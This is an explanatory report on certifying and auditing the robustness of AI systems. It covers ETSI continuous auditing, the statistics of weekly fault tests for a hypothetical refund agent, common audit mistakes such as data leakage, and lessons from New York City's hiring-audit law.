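A certifier could borrow the format for the detector. The plan might allow the maker to retrain the network every three months on pictures from the same type of press, with the same camera and the same stopping rule. Each version would have to meet the original pass marks on recordings that the developers had never seen. The impact assessment might list the risk that training on more dusty pictures could weaken the detector in oil mist, so the tester would repeat the oil mist test too. A version that failed would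 not be used in the factory, and the plan would not cover a new camera.

### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

A change plan covers the changes a supplier intends to make. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a method that also responds to unplanned ones. ETSI, a European standards body, published it in January 2026 as technical specification TS 104 008. The process has six main steps:

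1. **Collect the requirements.** The supplier gathers the relevant laws, standards, contracts and internal policies into one document. If they conflict, binding law takes priority.
2. **Turn them into metrics.** For each requirement, the supplier identifies the risk, a measurable quantity, a threshold with reasons, and how often to measure it. For the refund agent, the quantity could be double payments per 100 late replies.
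3. **Set the triggers.** A cycle starts on a schedule, after a planned event such as a new model version, or in response to a problem such as a shift in the data.
4. **Gather evidence automatically.** Software collects logs, model files and test results, calculates the metrics and compares them with the thresholds.
5. **Update the status.** If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives a conformity status. Otherwise the status is revoked or adjusted, and the next cycle checks whether the repair worked.
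6. **Review the report.** In a self-assessment, the supplier reviews the report and records the status. In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the report and the evidence, possibly through an automatic connection.

An accredited certifier can use the output of either path for what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which the certifier may renew or revoke based on current data. The supplier is responsible for providing genuine evidence, and the certifier for the rules that turn it into a decision. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* contrasts this with audit documents that describe how a system worked months ago. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment.

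One of ETSI's two worked examples is an assistant that summarises customers' messages and might leak personal data. Leaks may occur in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries, and software checks the rate weekly and after every new release. The sample report gives a leak rate of 0.3% and passes the system, but omits the number of items scanned. If the software found three leaks in 1,000 items, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 0.8%, which is above the permitted rate. ETSI requires suppliers to identify sources of uncertainty, so an auditor can insist on the number of items and an upper bound calculated from it.

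The other example is software that forecasts sales. It uses the population stability index, a common measure of how far current data have moved from the training data:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the training data in category *i*, and *qᵢ* is that category's share of the current data. In ETSI's example, the limit is 0.20. When the index is at 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days, the system becomes temporarily non-conformant, and the supplier has about a week to retrain it.

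The index can miss changes that matter. If refunds over €100 rise from 20% to 40% of the refund agent's requests, the index is (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2), or 0.196, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Neither worked example includes an injected fault. Logs from normal operation contain few late payment replies, so a robustness certificate needs regular fault tests as well as monitoring.

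### Fifty fault runs a week

Schweighofer and colleagues report that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors also consider what happens after certification by assessing the AI system's monitoring environment. They list missing controls for data drift among the common problems encountered. They offer current conclusions on post-certification requirements and a roadmap for further research, so a buyer should ask which surveillance terms apply to a particular certificate.

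For the refund agent, those terms could require 50 fault runs a week, each with a new order. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a week is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| True failure rate | At least one failure in a week | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 2% | 64% | 26% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% |

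If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the tester will probably notice within a week. During that week, the shop would pay one or two customers twice, assuming 100 refunds an hour and one late payment reply in 500. With annual testing, such a change would go unnoticed for six months on average.

This sensitivity also causes false alarms. An agent with an acceptable failure rate of 0.1% fails at least once in about 5% of weeks. Over a year of 2,600 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁰⁰, or about 93%. A certifier who withdrew the certificate after a single failure would withdraw it from nearly every such agent within a year.

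One failure should instead open an inquiry. The tester confirms that the fault occurred, reads the log and checks whether the agent, the model or the payment service has changed. The tester then makes 473 new runs with the same fault, and the certificate stands if no more than one fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes this check 92% of the time, compared with 5% for an agent at the 1% limit. The original failure stays on record whatever the result.

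Two failures in the same week justify suspending the certificate during the inquiry, because a good agent has such a week in only about 6% of years. The certifier should withdraw the certificate if the agent fails the larger test and the supplier cannot repair it.

These figures assume that a change affects all 50 runs. The certificate covers five payment faults, so each gets ten runs. If an update makes the agent pay twice after 5% of late replies but affects nothing else, a week's tests have only a 40% chance of revealing it. Fifty runs for each fault would bring that chance back to 92%, but a good agent would then fail at least one run in 22% of weeks. A cheaper additional safeguard is to search the shop's live payment records every day for two payments on the same return. This search covers every customer, but only fault tests can show how the agent would handle an outage that happens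 once a year.

### The cost of continuous checks and the risk of tuning

Computing time is probably a minor cost for the refund agent. Staff time costs more. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the supplier should expect 2.6 failures a year, and if each inquiry takes two working days, that is about five days of work. ETSI also expects suppliers to have monitoring infrastructure, staff who can turn legal requirements into metrics, and a named person responsible for each system's risks, which may be a lot for a small firm. Forster and colleagues reduce the labour with an automated pipeline that applies their scheme's technical methods to a model.

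Weekly tests are less useful for the detector. Fifty approaches, one every two minutes, would occupy the press for an hour and 40 minutes. If the miss rate rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, 61% of the weekly tests would still record no misses. A daily automatic check for dust and frozen pictures, with full tests after each change, would help the factory more.

A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful as the supplier learns what is in it. If the supplier edits the agent's instructions after every failure until the same 50 orders pass, a week without failures shows only that the agent can handle those orders. This risk is considerable under ETSI's method because the supplier proposes the metrics and runs the measurements.

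The certifier could keep 25 of the 50 weekly cases fixed, so that results can be compared from week to week, and draw the other 25 from a private collection. Suppose that after ten weeks the agent has failed none of the 250 fixed runs and eight of the 250 new ones. If it were equally likely to fail either kind, the chance of all eight failures being among the new cases would be less than 1 in 250. The supplier has probably tuned the agent to the fixed set, and the certifier should rely on the new cases alone. However, with only 25 new cases a week, an agent that fails 5% of the time would show at least one failure in only 72% of weeks.

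### Models bought from another company

The refund agent's supplier rents its language model, so another company can change the most important component without the supplier seeing the change. The supplier can reduce this risk by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of whichever one the company currently offers under the model's name. The agent should also log the version that answers each request. Server load can still affect a pinned model's answers, and pinning works only while the company keeps the old version available.

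The supplier therefore also needs a clause in its contract requiring notice before the company withdraws or replaces a version. Sixty days would be reasonable. The 1,500 runs needed to repeat 300 runs for each of five faults may take only a few nights, but repairs and the certifier's review could take weeks.

Schnurr finds that the AI Act has few rules on how companies should tell one another about modifications. Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs. The detector's maker could use that agreement to obtain notice of changes. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so its supplier has to negotiate for notice, and a small customer may get nothing beyond the model company's standard terms.

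ETSI's method lets the supplier's assessment software query the conformity status of an outside component if its provider offers a suitable interface, which could reveal a change quickly. But a model can meet all its provider's requirements and still lead the refund agent to pay the same refund twice, so the supplier also has to repeat the agent's fault tests.

The certificate should state what happens when the model changes. For the refund agent, it could read: "This certificate applies only while the agent uses the model version in Annex A. It lapses when the supplier switches to another version, unless the agent has already passed the tests in Annex B with that version."

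If the model company offers neither fixed versions nor notice of changes, the certifier can limit the certificate to behaviour that ordinary code controls. For example, a certificate that no payment is made twice could remain valid through several model changes, provided that every payment has to pass through the code that attaches the return number. The certificate would have to leave out whether the agent refunds the right customer, because that depends on the model.

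## How robustness audits go wrong

A certificate can be wrong from the day it is issued if the audit missed a serious defect. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found in suppliers' work over several years. An audit that overlooked one of these mistakes could pass a system that works badly. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show how often each mistake occurs, and it can't include mistakes that the auditors missed.

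### Test data the model has already seen

Data leakage occurs when a model learns from information it will not have in normal use, often the test data itself. The model then performs better in testing than in later use.

The paper's clearest case comes from a published medical study, not one of TÜV AUSTRIA's audits. Researchers trained a network to recognise pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They randomly assigned 80% of the X-rays to the training set and the rest to the validation set, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both. If a patient had four X-rays and one was in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the others was in the training set was 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. The network could therefore recognise patients instead of the disease. Performance fell in a later version, in which the researchers took account of which X-rays came from the same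 patient.

The invented person detector could easily have leakage between its training and test data, because its camera takes 25 nearly identical pictures a second. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found pictures from one video sequence in both the training and test data. A search for exact duplicates would miss these near-copies, so the auditor should test the detector on recordings from a new day and a different shift. A sharp rise in missed people suggests leakage, although the cause may instead be that the new conditions are harder.

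Data collection can also cause leakage. In another of the paper's examples, recordings of different bird species come from sources that compress sound differently, and the model learns to recognise the compression. Likewise, if the same employee did all the walking on the days with a dusty lens, the detector may have learned to recognise that employee's jacket.

### Missing places, groups and changes

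TÜV AUSTRIA's list of mistakes includes training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when customers will use it across Europe, and imitating certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures. In both cases, the system is neither trained nor tested on data from the real conditions. The auditor can list the sites, cameras and dates behind the test data and compare them with the places where the supplier sells the product. Any customer site with no matching test data needs an explanation.

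An average can hide neglected biases, just as it hid the detector's misses with a dusty lens. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine software that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, an accuracy of 80% could mean the software judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, the software must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach 80% overall. A single overall figure in a test report is therefore a warning sign, as is a group with only a handful of cases.

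Suppliers also fail to notice drift, which is a change in the inputs or in the correct answer for a given input. For example, a monitor that tracks only average brightness would miss a change from even lighting to one bright lamp and deep shadows. Other changes are harmless, such as an increase in red parts when the software handles both colours well. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend combining drift checks with performance measurements. If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the auditor can test it with altered data.

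Several smaller mistakes on the list also matter for robustness:

| Mistake | Why a weak system may pass | Sign in the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Test set too small | 94 correct answers out of 100 do not establish accuracy above 90%; 188 out of 200 do | No confidence limits |
| Measure that ignores the main risk | High accuracy can hide missed people | No separate figure for the dangerous error |
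| Attention only to cases that went well | A pattern in the failures goes unnoticed | Failures without explanations |
| Input checks never tested on their own | The model may cope in the test while the check does nothing | Results only for the whole system |
| No log of emergency responses | Nobody can tell how often the system needed them | No entries at the times of injected faults |

### What CertAInty's trials left unsettled

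The Swiss scheme CertAInty has two published worked examples, a system that finds construction vehicles and one that classifies skin lesions. Both use public image collections. ZHAW, the university that developed the scheme with CertX, presents the vehicle example as real-world validation, but *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems* (Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) calls it hypothetical. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) also mentions trials on industrial partners' products, but the partners asked for anonymity and the published examples are unrelated to those products.

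For the vehicle case, the researchers trained a version of the object detector YOLO on a collection of 12,963 pictures. They set a goal, which they called arbitrary, of more than 90% precision (the share of reported vehicles that are correct). The model reached the goal on the validation pictures, which the researchers had also used to decide when to stop training. On the separate test pictures, average precision across the seven vehicle types was about 87%, so an auditor who applied the goal there would have recorded a failure.

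Precision was also a questionable choice because it doesn't count vehicles the model misses. The model found only 59% of the mobile cranes. The test set contained about 23 cranes, so the true share could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%.

Billeter and colleagues simulated 13 disturbances, including noise, motion blur, fog, rain and dust. Performance fell significantly, especially when they combined disturbances. However, they had set no target ranges for the disturbed pictures and left this as the next step, so they could not use the results to pass or fail the system. They also left out deliberate attacks and drift.

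In the skin-lesion case, the researchers made 1,000 disturbed versions of every test picture at each level of disturbance. Accuracy was 71.3% with moderate noise and 67.5% with the strongest mixture of noise and brightness changes. The results table has no row for undisturbed pictures, so it doesn't show how much the disturbances reduced accuracy. It also lists an uncertainty of plus or minus 35 percentage points for the 67.5% figure, so the range extends to 102.5%. An auditor who sees an impossible value should ask how the supplier calculated the range.

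Forster and colleagues report that fairness has no universally accepted metrics, that human oversight is hard to test automatically, and that language models will need new requirements and methods. The certification scheme would therefore need more work before it could cover the hypothetical refund agent. ZHAW reports that CertX already uses the framework to assess AI products, so a buyer should ask CertX which target ranges it applied.

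*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) followed software that recognises emotions in faces through a complete cycle of assessment and repair, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The paper reports that technical tests revealed reliability problems that a review of documents could have missed.

### Faults that limited access hides

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they can easily miss rare failures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more positive about black-box tests because they work with any kind of model, but it recommends them as a minimum, which doesn't rule out asking for more.

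Providers worry that an audit could expose trade secrets or let someone copy a valuable model. When Google lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, it also claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Three kinds of safeguard against leaks have been proposed. The auditor could run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying of the model, an arrangement called "de facto white-box" access. The auditor could also work in a secure room on the provider's premises, or accept legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. These safeguards address much of the concern about secrecy, but they cost money and leave the provider in control of the equipment.

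Casper and colleagues discuss attacks and methods for studying models rather than fault injection. Applied to fault tests, their levels of access would have roughly these consequences:

| Access | Fault tests it allows | Fault tests it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Dusty or blurred pictures, reworded requests | Bit flips in the weights; lost messages between components |
| Grey-box | The same, with some internal values to show the effect | Bit flips; searches that use gradients |
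| De facto white-box | Bit flips and gradient searches on the provider's equipment | The same tests on the auditor's own hardware |
| White-box | Bit flips and gradient searches on the auditor's equipment | Late or lost replies from outside services |
| Outside-the-box only | None, though the auditor can look for leakage and gaps in the fault list | All of them |

An auditor needs control of a test installation to delay a payment reply or unplug a camera, but giving the auditor that control reveals few secrets. If the refund agent's supplier cites trade secrets as a reason for refusing to let the auditor delay replies in a test copy, the auditor should be sceptical. A report of "no faults found" that doesn't list the parts the auditor could disturb is a sign that the supplier restricted access in this way.

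### Who pays and who chooses the scope

Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, and the same is common for AI certificates. An auditor who fails a client may lose the next contract. The client may also influence the scope, and a narrow scope can produce a favourable result without any false statements. For example, the detector's maker could advertise it for dusty workshops but commission an audit that tests it with a clean lens. A gap between the scope sentence and the advertising is a sign of this problem.

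A supplier can also try several auditors until one passes its product. If each of three firms independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious defect, the chance that at least one will pass the product is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Lam and colleagues observe that most AI auditing efforts do not publish their results or procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, so buyers may never hear of the failed audits. A buyer can ask the supplier about earlier audits and ask the certifier how many applicants it has refused.

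Lam and colleagues mention several remedies, including banning auditors from selling other services to the clients they audit, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government select them. Government selection would do the most to break the commercial link between auditors and clients. Liability might make auditors more careful, but it could also lead them to narrow the scope of their audits. Publishing every verdict, including the failures, seems an easy first step.

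### What happened under New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. These audits compare how a tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They don't test robustness, but the law's problems with coverage, metrics and enforcement could also affect a law requiring robustness audits.

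Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. Nobody can tell from that count how many employers ignored the law and how many had no tool it covers.

The prescribed metric can also miss the problem. For tools that give candidates a score, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The tool treats the groups equally by this measure, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20. Similarly, a robustness law that required every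 detector to be tested at one fixed level of dust could miss failures at other levels.

Auditors have also struggled with the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) collects and analyses audits made under the law, and lists data reliability among the challenges. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which developed software to help employers comply.

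Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. In a sample of 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations that the city's enforcement agency had missed, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate.

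If all 17 were real violations, the agency detected about 6% of the known total. The Comptroller's team may also have missed some, so the true share could be lower.

### Measuring how many faults auditors find

The New York comparison was between two groups of reviewers, neither of which knew the true number of violations. Experimenters who plant the faults themselves have a known number to check auditors' findings against. Owotogbe and colleagues have already suggested giving several auditors the same system, and planting faults in it would show which auditors were right.

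An experimenter could use the refund agent as the test case and prepare a copy with ten defects of different kinds. One makes the agent pay twice after a lost reply, another puts test conversations into the training data, and a third removes stale order records from the fault list. Eight audit teams receive this copy, and eight others receive a version without the planted defects to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. All the teams have the same access, time and budget, and they don't know which version they have.

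The experimenter should compare verdicts as well as detection rates, because a team might find the double payments and grade them as minor. Eight teams would give only a rough estimate: if four of them found a particular defect, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 16% to 84%. If 15 out of 30 teams found it, the interval would still run from 31% to 69%. Pooling the results for all ten defects would give a more precise estimate, but not as precise as 80 independent observations would, because a careful team will probably do well on most of the defects.

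The experiment would also show whether a second audit is worth its price. If two teams each find six of the ten defects and their successes are independent, together they should find about eight. But if both find the same six, the second audit adds nothing, and using different methods might help more than hiring a second team with the same checklist.

Planted defects can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a team finds eight of the ten planted defects and four real ones, its detection rate is 80%, which suggests that the system had about five real defects (4 / 0.8) and that one probably remains. This assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic if the experimenter plants only obvious ones. Teams that know they are in an experiment may also search harder than usual. A certifier could reduce this problem by occasionally sending its own auditors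 a prepared system as if it came from an ordinary client.

A buyer would learn a lot from the detection rate. Suppose 20% of submitted systems have a serious defect and auditors never reject a good system. If auditors catch 60% of the defective ones, about 9% of certified systems have a serious defect (0.08 / 0.88). If they catch 90%, the share falls to about 2.4%. Accreditation bodies are well placed to collect these figures, and Singapore's programme for AI testers could use planted faults to test each firm.
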